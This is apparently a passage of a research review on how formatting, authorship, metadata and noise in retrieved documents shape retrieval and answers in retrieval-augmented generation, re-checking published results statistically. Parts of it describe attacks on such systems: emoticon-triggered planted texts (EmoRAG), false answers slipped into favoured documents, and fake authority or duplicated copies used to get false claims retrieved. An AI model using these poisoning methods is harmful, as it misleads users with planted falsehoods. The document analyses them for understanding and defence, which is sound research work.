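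"Format" also means three different things in this research. It can be a wrapper, such as SURE's template, which leaves every word of the passage in place. It can be markup that takes up space in the prompt and displaces text the reader needed. Or it can be structure that carries information, such as the rows and columns that link the number 49 to indium. Only a wrapper is clearly a spurious feature. When markup displaces the answer or a converter flattens a table, the reader receives different content, so a different answer may be reasonable.

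### Raw HTML and cleaned HTML

Tan and colleagues argue that developers should give the model HTML instead of plain text, to keep headings and table structure. They took 400 questions from each of several public datasets and used Bing to find web pages for them.

In their clearest test of format, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct received the pages as raw HTML, plain text, Markdown or cleaned HTML, in a prompt of up to 128,000 tokens. Cleaning removes styles, scripts, comments, empty tags and long tag attributes, and merges needlessly nested tags, but keeps the text and basic structure. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and many ASQA questions are ambiguous.

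| Form of the pages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | ASQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 46.75 | 81.50 | 44.00 | 28.00 | 3.25 |
| Plain text | 59.75 | 93.50 | 59.75 | 41.00 | 8.75 |
| Markdown | 57.00 | 92.00 | 56.00 | 39.00 | 8.25 |
| Cleaned HTML | 58.00 | 95.00 | 58.75 | 42.25 | 10.75 |

Raw HTML did much worse than the other formats, and the prompt's length limit is enough to explain the gap. Twenty raw pages come to about 1.6 million tokens, so with a limit of 128,000 tokens the model received only about 8 percent of the text.

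The scores don't clearly favour either cleaned HTML or plain text. The differences range from 1.75 points in favour of plain text to 2 points in favour of HTML, or at most eight answers out of 400. A net gain of eight answers would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 16 answers had changed between right and wrong. Tan and colleagues mark most of the cleaned-HTML scores as significantly better than the baselines, but the marks can't refer to the comparison with plain text, because they also appear for Natural Questions and ASQA, where plain text scored higher.

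The paper's main results come from a different test that allowed only about 4,000 tokens of retrieved material. To fit the pages into that space, an embedding model first deletes the blocks of HTML least similar to the question. A small language model, which Tan and colleagues trained on 2,635 examples, then prunes what remains. With Llama-3.1-70B answering the questions, this pipeline scored 60.5 percent on Natural Questions and 46.25 percent on HotpotQA, compared with 59.5 and 41.75 percent for plain-text chunks ranked by the same embedding model.

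This comparison changes both the format and the selection method. When Tan and colleagues removed the trained pruner, HTML's score fell to 57.75 percent on Natural Questions and 38.75 percent on HotpotQA, and it did worse than the plain-text chunks on all five collections in the table. The lead seems to come from the trained pruner. Showing that HTML itself helps would require training a similar pruner for plain text and comparing the results.

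### Why another test found a large loss

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PixelRAG*, came to the opposite view of HTML. They mainly propose giving the reader model screenshots of web pages, but they also tested HTML. They cut Wikipedia's HTML into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens at natural boundaries, such as section headings and table rows, and compared these with 1,024-token chunks of plain text from Wikipedia. The reader model received three chunks per question.

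On Natural Questions, accuracy fell 29.4 points, from 55.9 percent with plain text to 26.5 percent with HTML. It fell 24.1 points on a subset with answers in tables and 9.4 points on SimpleQA. Retrieval seemed about as good with HTML, since the chunks came from the right article for 47.9 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, against 45.8 percent with plain text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the HTML tags interfered with the model's reading of the retrieved text.

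| | Tan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Retrieved material | Whole web pages, up to 128,000 tokens | Three Wikipedia chunks of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Natural Questions, plain text | 59.75 | 55.9 |
| Natural Questions, raw HTML | 46.75 | 26.5 |
| Natural Questions, cleaned HTML | 58.00 | Not tested |

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Raw HTML lowered accuracy in both, and only one tested cleaned HTML, which did about as well as plain text. Cleaning cut the pages to about 6 percent of their original length, so most of what was left fit in the long prompt. The 4-billion-parameter reader in the other paper had neither cleaned HTML nor a long prompt. The readers also differ greatly in size, so the two experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from cleaning and how much from the model. Testing the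 small reader on cleaned HTML would help separate the two effects.

The retrieval result also doesn't show that the reader received the answer, because a chunk from the right article may not contain it. Wikipedia took up 25.7 million chunks as HTML but only 15.7 million as plain text, so an HTML chunk held roughly 60 percent as much of an article as a plain-text one. This left the reader with less text to find the answer in, which probably explains some of the loss that Wang and colleagues attribute to reading.

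Missing text can't fully explain the score of 26.5 percent, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.4 percent without any documents. The reader was instructed to use only the evidence provided, so it may have refused questions it could have answered from memory, much as "NO-RES" seems to have affected SURE's results.

Wang and colleagues tested reading separately from retrieval in a second experiment. They retrieved plain-text chunks as usual, then replaced each one with the matching part of the original HTML page. This lengthened the retrieved material from about 7,600 characters to 28,900, which still fitted easily into the prompt. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 71.6 to 59.8 percent. Tags can therefore reduce a small reader model's accuracy even when they don't push any text out of the prompt.

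The size of these losses is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which model was the reader. It names Qwen3-VL-4B for the second experiment, but the 71.6 percent for plain text is Qwen3.5-4B's score. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 69.0 percent on SimpleQA with plain text. If it was the reader, the loss would be 9.2 points, and a reported loss of 2.4 points in a parallel test on news articles would become a gain of 0.7.

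The same mix-up of readers may have affected the 29.4-point loss. Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 29.4 percent on Natural Questions with plain text, so if the readers were mixed up, the loss from using HTML would be only about 3 points. This is uncertain, because the paper names Qwen3.5-4B for that experiment and the scores on one of the other benchmarks fit that model better. The loss on SimpleQA is more reliable because it is at least 9 points with either reader.

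Accuracy with plain text also depends on the program that extracts it. Wang and colleagues extracted text from Wikipedia pages with two programs, and accuracy on SimpleQA was 71.6 percent with Trafilatura and 60.7 percent with mwparserfromhell. This gap is larger than most of the differences between formats, and it was widest on questions with answers in tables.

### When structure carries the answer

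One SimpleQA question is who received an honorable mention for the 1996 Morgan Prize, an award for mathematics students. Wikipedia groups the names by year, but the text extractor Trafilatura turned the page into a flat, dashed list and lost that grouping. The reader model answered Kiran Kedlaya, who received the honorable mention for 1995, although the correct name, Lenhard Ng, was also in the passage. The model answered correctly when given a screenshot of the original list.

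On SimpleQA, screenshots did better than Trafilatura's text by 9.1 points on questions whose answers were in tables, but by only 0.5 points when they were in lists. Part of the advantage on tables came from retrieval. The retriever found the relevant part of the page for 34.8 percent of the table questions when searching screenshots, compared with 23.8 percent when searching text.

Scanned documents add another difficulty because a program must first recognize their characters and layout. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, a test with 8,498 questions, built from 8,561 pages of textbooks, contracts, financial reports and other documents. The study separated semantic noise from formatting noise. Semantic noise consists of recognition errors that change the content, such as a misread digit. Formatting noise consists of extra spaces, bold and italic commands,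 and inconsistent ways of writing the same table or formula. To compare the two kinds fairly, the researchers matched them by the share of questions whose supporting text had changed.

Severe semantic noise cut the performance of most retrievers and readers by nearly half. Formatting noise barely affected questions about ordinary text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's answer scores by up to 9.1 percent. The larger Qwen2-72B's scores fell by about 7 percent when it was given the right page. In the full pipeline, though, they fell more than those of the small readers, because its answers depended more on whether the retriever had found the right material.

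OHRBench altered the formatting inside a page, whereas SURE only added a wrapper to ordinary passages. The two studies also used different instructions and scoring. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though HTML changed many answers in SURE. Neither study gives a general estimate of how much formatting matters.

Zhang and colleagues also compared tables in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language used for scientific papers. HTML was the worst for retrieval. For reading, HTML and LaTeX did about equally well and Markdown did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Markdown's lack of merged cells. Standard Markdown, unlike HTML, cannot record that a heading such as "2023" spans four quarterly columns. The best combination in the full pipeline still used Markdown, because better retrieval made up for worse reading.

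A developer can use different formats for retrieval and answering. The system can search a compact version of a table and then give the answering model a fuller one, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced text chunks with HTML. Their results also suggest that the fuller version needs cleaning first.

### HTML and Markdown tables in newer models

*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (Alonso and Lapata, 2026) tested questions about financial documents, with the same tables supplied as HTML or Markdown. Most of the questions require calculations. MultiHiertt has 1,044 questions on short documents, typically with three tables. The paper's sample of FinLongDocQA has 400 questions on long documents, typically with 80 tables over 100 pages. The table shows accuracy in percent and how many fewer tokens the model processed with Markdown, including the tokens it generated.

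| Model and test | HTML | Markdown | Tokens saved with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V, MultiHiertt | 40.1 | 40.6 | 17% |
| Qwen 3 VL-8B, MultiHiertt | 38.5 | 39.2 | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, MultiHiertt | 39.6 | 40.0 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MultiHiertt | 35.5 | 36.7 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, MultiHiertt | 44.2 | 43.5 | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, FinLongDocQA | 29.0 | 28.5 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, FinLongDocQA | 44.5 | 49.2 | 14% |

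The format made almost no difference to accuracy on the short documents. This is surprising, because many of the tables have several levels of headings, which HTML can represent but Markdown cannot. These models may be better at working out which columns a heading covers, or the questions may rarely depend on this. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their finding that Markdown was harder to read may be out of date.

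The largest difference is Gemma's gain of 4.7 points on long documents, a net 19 more correct answers out of 400. The gain would be statistically significant if no more than 94 answers changed between right and wrong. That is plausible, but the published totals don't show how many changed. Qwen showed no such gain on the same questions.

Removing irrelevant tables had a larger effect than changing their format. Alonso and Lapata had the models first name the tables they needed and then answer from those. With Markdown tables, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the long documents from 28.5 to 43.0 percent but lowered Gemma's from 49.2 to 44.8 percent, so removing tables isn't a safe default either.

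Format also seems to be a minor problem in finding the right table. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built sets of tables that look almost alike, with only one table in each set containing the answer. For example, a question about late deliveries in the third quarter of 2023 might match a table of late deliveries from another period. They wrote the tables in six formats, including CSV (values separated by commas), HTML, Markdown and full sentences.

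With one embedding model, the right table came first for 18.6 to 25.7 percent of questions, depending on the format. These percentages are consistent with a set of 70 questions, so the best and worst formats probably differ by only five questions. In every format, the retriever usually found the right group of similar tables but ranked the wrong one first. On the full benchmark, the best reader score (overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) was 0.755 with the right table and 0.330 with the five highest-ranked tables, and rewriting the tables would do little to close that gap.

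### When JSON adds information

A JSON file may contain more information than the Markdown version of the same document, although the two are often compared as if only the format differed. In *MinerU-Popo*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) developed a program that repairs scanned documents, for example by rejoining tables split across pages. They gave its output to Gemini-3-Flash as JSON or Markdown. Overall accuracy was 64.2 percent with JSON and 65.5 percent with Markdown.

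The two formats' averages are close, but their scores differ widely on some types of question. Markdown did better than JSON on questions about text (75.5 against 70.7 percent), questions that combined text with other elements (63.2 against 58.6) and questions about the hierarchy of sections (81.5 against 71.1). JSON did much better on questions about where something appears on the page (61.6 against 41.7).

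The JSON version included the coordinates of each element, and the Markdown version did not. Coordinates are necessary for questions about location but only take up space for other questions. The result therefore mostly reflects what each file contained and doesn't show that JSON syntax is worse than Markdown syntax. An XML version scored only 52.2 percent, but it came from a different system without the repairs, so that score isn't evidence against XML.

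*Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, by Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), tests JSON-LD, a kind of JSON that many websites already publish. It is a block of data inside a page's HTML that describes the page's contents, such as a restaurant's address and opening hours, to search engines. In the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 349 questions about four websites, and a model judge scored the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5.

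Adding JSON-LD raised the average score from 3.62 to 3.89. The paper gives the gain as 0.17, although these averages differ by 0.27. Nearly all of the increase came from the legal website, where the score rose from 3.36 to 4.20. The travel website's score rose by 0.14, and scores for the other two fell slightly.

The search index accepted only about the first 20,000 characters of a page, and the JSON-LD typically began around character 18,500, so it was often incomplete or missing from the index. This may explain why it helped so little. But the reference answers came from the same structured data, which probably favoured the pages that included it. The researchers also work for WordLift, the company whose platform supplied the data.

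Another version of the pages included the linked data as ordinary text, and the average score rose to 4.69. On the travel website, it rose from 2.19 to 4.92, because details such as cuisine and opening hours had not been readable in the plain HTML. On the shopping website, where prices and specifications were already visible, the score stayed at about 4.9. The new pages also had a different layout, but this pattern suggests that the added facts caused most of the improvement.

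### Choosing a format

For articles and other continuous prose, plain text or light Markdown is a sensible default. Raw HTML leaves less room for evidence and did worst in SURE and in both studies of web pages. The advantage of plain text or light Markdown is strongest for reader models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and for short prompts. With a large reader model and a long prompt, well-cleaned HTML seems to do no harm, but it has no clear advantage on ordinary factual questions.

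Questions about tables need more care, because a poor converter can remove the answer or its connection to the right row. Before comparing formats, it helps to check a sample of converted tables by eye. If conversion keeps the tables intact, Markdown is usually cheaper than HTML and, for recent models, about as accurate. Tables with merged cells are the main reason to test HTML as well. Coordinates, dates and other fields should stay in the prompt in any format when users ask about them.

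Judging by McMillan's database queries, the choice between YAML, JSON and Markdown seems to matter less on average for the more capable commercial models. Eliav's results are a reason to test again if the prompt will exceed about 64,000 tokens. A useful test would use the developer's own questions, reader model and instruction, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

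## How wording, authorship and metadata affect which document is believed

SURE gives the reader model one document at a time, but a working system selects from many documents to fill the prompt, and the ones it selects may contradict each other. Surface features can therefore affect both which documents the system selects and which of those the reader model bases its answer on.

### Machine-written text in search results

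Many web pages now contain text that a language model wrote or rewrote. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied how retrievers rank such text in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite every text in two collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (Wikipedia passages), and mixed the originals and the rewritten copies in one corpus. Human judges compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version Llama 2 had written. By majority vote, they found the two versions equally relevant to the query in 98 to 100 percent of cases.

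The table shows the percentage of queries for which a relevant text of each kind ranked first. BM25 is an older method that matches words, while ANCE, TAS-B and Contriever compare embeddings. The last row adds monoT5, a language model that reorders BM25's top 100 results.

| Ranking method | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
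| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| TAS-B | 20.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Contriever | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| BM25, then monoT5 | 19.7 | 39.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

The embedding models and monoT5 put the machine-written version first more often than the human-written one. BM25 tended to rank the human-written version higher, but it no longer put that version first more often when ChatGPT did the rewriting.

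Dai and colleagues call the preference for machine-written text *source bias*. On SciFact, they report a 47 percent gap for ANCE, calculated as the difference between its scores for machine-written and human-written text divided by their average. This means that when ANCE ranked a relevant text first, that text was machine-written 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased retriever. For TAS-B on NQ320K, that share was only 52 percent.

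In this experiment, the bias would rarely change an answer, because both versions had the same meaning. The gap was also smaller across the top five results, so a system that retrieves five documents would often get both versions. Source bias is more harmful when the machine-written text contains an error that the human-written text does not, but the experiment did not test this case.

### Perplexity or training?

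One proposed cause is perplexity, or how unpredictable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Language models tend to choose probable tokens, so the text they write usually has low perplexity.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers built on pretrained language models give higher scores to text with low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures to vary how predictable the text was. The average relevance score from the retriever ANCE fell as perplexity rose, with correlations below −0.8 in all three collections.

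They then estimated the causal effect of perplexity with a method that uses authorship as an indirect measure of it. Because there are only two kinds of author, human and machine, the estimate amounts to

effect = difference in average relevance score / difference in average perplexity

where both differences are between the machine-written and human-written versions. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, which would mean that lower perplexity raises the score.

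This method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. But rewriting a text also changes its vocabulary, its sentence structure and often its length. If any of these changes raised the score, the method would count the gain as an effect of perplexity. As long as machine-written text has lower perplexity, the estimate will be negative for any retriever that scores such text higher, whatever the reason.

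Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human-written and machine-written versions of each text to see whether the one with lower perplexity also got the higher score. It did in about half of the pairs or fewer, which is no better than chance. For Contriever on SciFact, the figure was 42.2 percent. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with labelled passages, Contriever clearly favoured machine-written text, but the figure was still only 46.1 percent. The perplexity measurements may be imprecise, because they come from attaching an output layer from BERT, an older language model, to the retriever's own encoder.

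Training data seems to explain source bias better. Before Contriever was trained on MS MARCO, it ranked a relevant human-written text first for 27.7 percent of SciFact queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 22.7 percent. After the training, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 percent.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained specifically on relevance labels leaned towards machine-written text on every dataset, though not always by a significant amount. General-purpose embedding models varied. GTE leaned towards machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE leaned towards human-written text on 12. Training three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO moved their rankings towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 comparisons.

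Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels in their training data. Passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these qualities as signs of relevance, much as the pneumonia model learned to rely on the metal token in chest X-rays.

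Perplexity is probably only a small part of this shortcut. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with relevance scores was between −0.021 and −0.033, so it accounted for at most about 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. But much of that variation presumably comes from differences in topic, so perplexity could matter more between two versions of the same text.

Xion and Nejdl provide the most direct evidence that training affects whether a retriever favours human-written or machine-written text. They trained Contriever on either the original NQ320K passages or Llama 2's rewrites of them. After training on the originals, it ranked a relevant human-written text first for 41.7 percent of queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 14.6 percent. With the rewrites, the figures were 22.1 and 36.7 percent. Training on rewrites also moved the other three retrievers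 towards machine-written text, although one of them still favoured human-written text.

### Short passages and exact matches

Retrievers are also sensitive to length, position and spelling. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the facts. The two documents in each pair differed in one respect, and each type of difference was tested with 250 queries.

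The retrievers generally scored documents higher if they were shorter, had the answer at the beginning, or repeated the name from the query. They also favoured documents that spelled the name as the query did. For the query "When was Seyhun born?", a document about "Seyhun" scored higher than one about "Houshang Seyhoun", although both gave his date of birth.

Passage length affects the size of source bias but not its direction. Machine-written passages are often shorter than the originals, but when Huang and colleagues lengthened them until they were longer than the human ones, retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured the machine-written versions.

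A preference for short documents can be reasonable. If a sentence and a full page both contain the answer, the sentence takes up less of the prompt and gives the reader less to search through. The preference is a problem when the shorter document lacks the answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues tested several features together by having eight retrievers rank two documents. One was short and repeated the subject's name but did not give the answer. The other gave the answer in one sentence, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8 percent of cases.

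This is an unusually hard test, because eight of the nine sentences in the second document are about something else. If asked which document was about the subject, a person would probably choose the first one too. But long web pages often mention a fact only in passing, so a system that retrieves whole pages could miss it for the same reason.

A good reader model can't make up for missing evidence. GPT-4o answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly with the document that contained the answer, but with the short document that lacked it, GPT-4o did about as well as with no document. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document, the retrievers always ranked it above the correct one. The researchers report that accuracy with this altered document was 34 percent lower than with no document.

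### A matching emoticon

In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case of exact matching. They planted five texts containing an emoticon (a face made of keyboard characters) in a database of millions of entries, then added the same emoticon to queries unrelated to those texts.

When a query contained an emoticon, the seven retrievers returned the planted texts almost every time. This happened with about 83 percent of the emoticons tested, in tests that covered general questions, web searches and programming. The planted texts never appeared when the query had no emoticon, so a developer who tested only ordinary queries would not notice the problem. The researchers attribute the effect partly to emoticons being rare in training data, which leaves retrievers with unstable representations of them.

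Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger retrievers are more vulnerable. In every test, the four models with about 7 billion parameters returned all the planted texts and nothing else, for a score of 1.00. But the smaller models scored 0.96 to 0.99, and the models also differed in training. The results show that larger retrievers are not safer, but they are weak evidence that size increases vulnerability.

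The attack also requires the emoticon to be in the query, so an attacker who can only add documents to the database can't affect users who never type the emoticon.

### Which document the reader follows

The documents in a prompt may make conflicting claims, and the model may have to choose between them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this with 238 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected 2,208 paragraphs from web pages and showed each model pairs of them, one supporting yes and one supporting no, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

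In tests of five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, a paragraph's readability had no clear relation to its win rate. For every model except GPT-4, the win rate was strongly related to how similar the paragraph's embedding was to the question's.

The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs and compared the effects with those of a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, supplying more information or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. Adding a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

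Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people use to judge credibility. Ignoring those features is not always a mistake. References that a language model adds to an existing paragraph do not make its claims better supported, and a reader that trusted them would be easier to mislead. The models' response to the sentence at the top is a clearer fault, because that sentence changed their answers even though it contained no evidence about the answer.

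### Named sources and repetition

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of named sources in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organizations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the facts were invented, the 13 open models tested could not answer from memory.

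Each model chose between the two answers, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. The researchers measured the change in the probability of answer A:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources. If the probability rises to 0.65 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports answer B, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

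Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. In SURE, a link to Wikipedia or Twitter had little effect on accuracy, but the model had no competing document to choose.

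Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the social media user's table appeared twice, the average shift was 30 points, and every model favoured it over the government agency's table. The shift was 34 points when two identical tables came from different users, but only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources.

A simple calculation shows why this is a fault. Suppose government agencies are right 90 percent of the time and social media users 60 percent, their errors are independent, and one of the two answers must be correct. With one source on each side, the odds in favour of the agency are

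(0.9 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 : 1

If a second user independently supports the other answer, the odds fall to

(0.9 × 0.4²) : (0.1 × 0.6²) = 4 : 1

Repeating the first user's table should leave the odds at 6 to 1. Yet the models responded almost as strongly to a copy as to a second source, and much less to a second source without a copy. This is a problem for RAG because websites often copy each other, and a retriever that ranks one copy highly will probably rank the others highly too.

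Being forced to choose between two answers does not explain the models' preferences. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two answers in most cases, and 11 of the 13 models ranked the source types in the same order as before.

### Dates and model-written text

Publication dates help to settle some conflicts, as with the NBA three-point record, but not others. Wan and colleagues found one web page that described Florida panthers as under threat and another that reported a recovery. The more recent page deserves more weight on the panthers' current status, but a later publication date is a much weaker reason to trust a page on a question such as the year of a battle.

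*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a benchmark where experts labelled the types of conflict between search results. The types include outdated information and differing opinions, which the paper argues models should handle differently. Models performed better when prompted to reason about the type of conflict.

Neither Wan and colleagues nor Schuster and colleagues tested whether models give too much weight to recent dates. A researcher could test this by swapping the dates on two conflicting documents and comparing the answers. A good model should often change its answer about the panthers but rarely its answer about the battle.

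It is less clear whether readers favour model-written text than whether retrievers do. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred model-generated information when documents conflicted. But when Wan and colleagues had a model rewrite paragraphs in a more objective or technical style, the rewrites did no better than the control. These results may differ because text written to answer a particular question is more relevant to it than a rewritten web page. If so, models would be favouring relevant text, and who wrote it would matter little.

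### When a preference is justified

Preferring certain sources is sound if they are more often right about that kind of question, as a civil registry is about dates of birth. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but note that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can influence an institution, and people from marginalized groups may describe their own situation more accurately than an official body.

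A general preference for some news outlets over others is harder to justify. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues studied citations of news articles from 2024 and found that language models consistently favoured left-leaning sources. Whether that is an error depends on how accurate the outlets were on each topic, which can't be determined from their political leaning alone.

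A feature's value as evidence also depends on who controls it. Anyone can publish several copies of a false claim, add an official-sounding name to the text, or have a language model polish it. The experiments suggest that these changes can make a system more likely to retrieve or repeat the claim. As these tricks spread, the features also become less informative about honest documents.

A model's reliance on wording, authorship and metadata is a security weakness because attackers can exploit it without access to the model. Tran and colleagues describe the corpus as a particularly exposed part of a RAG system, since many attacks only require adding documents to it. Some attacks in their survey imitate features that retrievers favour, and some add signs of authority so that the model will accept a false claim.

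Some metadata is harder to fake. A web crawler can record a page's domain and the date it first found the page. An attacker would have to take over a government website to publish under its domain, but could type the agency's name or an earlier date into any page. If a system puts both kinds of information into the prompt as ordinary text, the model may be unable to tell which kind the system has checked.

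## When a surface change improves the answer

The model preferences that a dishonest publisher can exploit sometimes help the user. Yang and colleagues conclude from SURE that not every spurious feature is harmful. On known questions with golden documents, wins exceeded losses in 6 of the 15 conditions for Mistral and 9 of the 15 for Llama.

Some of these surpluses are tiny, so the table below gives McNemar's test statistics for the more notable cases, calculated from the published rates and pair counts. The threshold for significance at the 5 percent level is again 3.84.

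| Change and model | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by another model, Mistral | 5.91 | 6.47 | 71.81 to 72.36 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten by another model, Llama | 5.89 | 7.69 | 65.62 to 67.43 | 21 |
| Markdown, Mistral | 3.98 | 3.53 | 70.81 to 70.36 | 3.0 |
| Markdown, Llama | 2.32 | 5.45 | 63.91 to 67.04 | 132 |
| Wikipedia link, Mistral | 3.78 | 3.91 | 65.04 to 65.17 | 0.2 |
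| Wikipedia link, Llama | 2.11 | 4.44 | 55.77 to 58.10 | 88 |
| Twitter link, Mistral | 2.68 | 3.73 | 65.04 to 66.08 | 19 |
| Twitter link, Llama | 2.27 | 3.62 | 55.77 to 57.11 | 33 |

The rewrite gave Mistral a net 51 more correct answers in 9,249 pairs, which could easily be chance, and gave Llama 158 more in 8,768 pairs. Markdown gave Llama 328 more correct answers in 10,481 pairs, the clearest gain in the table, but Mistral did slightly worse with it. The benefit depends on both the model and the format, so a developer who changed models could lose it.

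Pairs that share a question are not independent, and the most extreme correction for this would reduce Llama's statistic to about 6 for Markdown and about 1 for the rewrite. But in a separate check on the unknown questions, Llama gained about 1.9 points from each change, so both gains are probably real.

The gains from links are less useful than they look, because they seem to be measured against the lower accuracy with HTML. The Wikipedia link recovered less than a third of the accuracy Llama had lost with HTML. Trust in Wikipedia is a poor explanation for the gains, because Mistral gained from the Twitter link but not from the Wikipedia one.

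### Noise that raised accuracy

In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that three of the seven types of noise they define are beneficial: semantic, datatype and illegal sentence noise. They built a benchmark called NoiserBench, in which a model chooses between the correct answer, two false answers and "Uncertain".

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the model only the golden document. The results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B are averages over seven datasets. The last column averages eight models on RGB, a set of 300 questions based on recent news.

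| Type of noise | What it consists of | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Eight models, RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Passages supporting a false answer | −41.0 | −52.5 | −46.8 |
| Supportive | Relevant passages without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 | −6.0 |
| Orthographic | Spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| Semantic | Off-topic passages | +2.2 | +0.1 | −9.9 |
| Datatype | Web links or code mixed into the text | +0.3 | +1.7 | +5.9 |
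| Illegal sentence | Strings of random words | +3.3 | +1.7 | +7.4 |
| Prior | A false assumption in the question | Separate test | Separate test | Separate test |

Only two of NoiserBench's noise types, datatype and orthographic noise, are surface features in SURE's sense, and one improved answers while the other made them worse. Counterfactual, supportive and semantic noise add passages with different content, and prior noise changes the question. Random words make no claims, but they add text rather than change the form of the same document.

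Wu and colleagues found that inserting links and code improved answers, but their test has a flaw. ChatGPT made the insertions, and its prompt included the question and the answer along with the evidence, so it may also have stated the answer more plainly. A better test would insert the same links by a fixed rule that doesn't use the answer.

The gain from random words on RGB comes mostly from Llama-2-13B, which scored 29.3 percent with the golden document alone, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 72.3 percent with random words added. Without this model, the average gain falls from 7.4 to 2.3 points. Since the golden document contains the answer, the low score probably reflects a problem with the task format, similar to the one Llama-3 had in the replication by Mazuryk and colleagues.

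Semantic noise, or off-topic text, helps only some models. It lowered Vicuna-13B's accuracy on RGB from 80.3 to 52.0 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models can ignore it and even benefit from it, but their example, Llama-3-70B, gained only a third of a percentage point, or one question out of 300.

They propose that beneficial noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence in the golden document. To test the first two ideas, they compared by hand 100 pairs of outputs from each of seven datasets. On average, the reasoning was clearer with noise in 37 of the 100 pairs and without it in 31, and the format was better with noise in 26 and without it in 23. Pooling the datasets gives McNemar statistics of about 3.7 for reasoning and 1.3 for format, so neither difference is convincing. The models' outputs generally showed less uncertainty with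 noise, but that does not explain why random words would have this effect.

### Why a change might help

In SURE, the complex rewrite, with longer sentences and more advanced vocabulary, raised Llama's accuracy on known questions by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the simple rewrite. These results don't fit well with the idea that rewriting helps by making the text clearer. Both rewrites may have turned flattened tables into ordinary sentences, which would help a reader regardless of the vocabulary.

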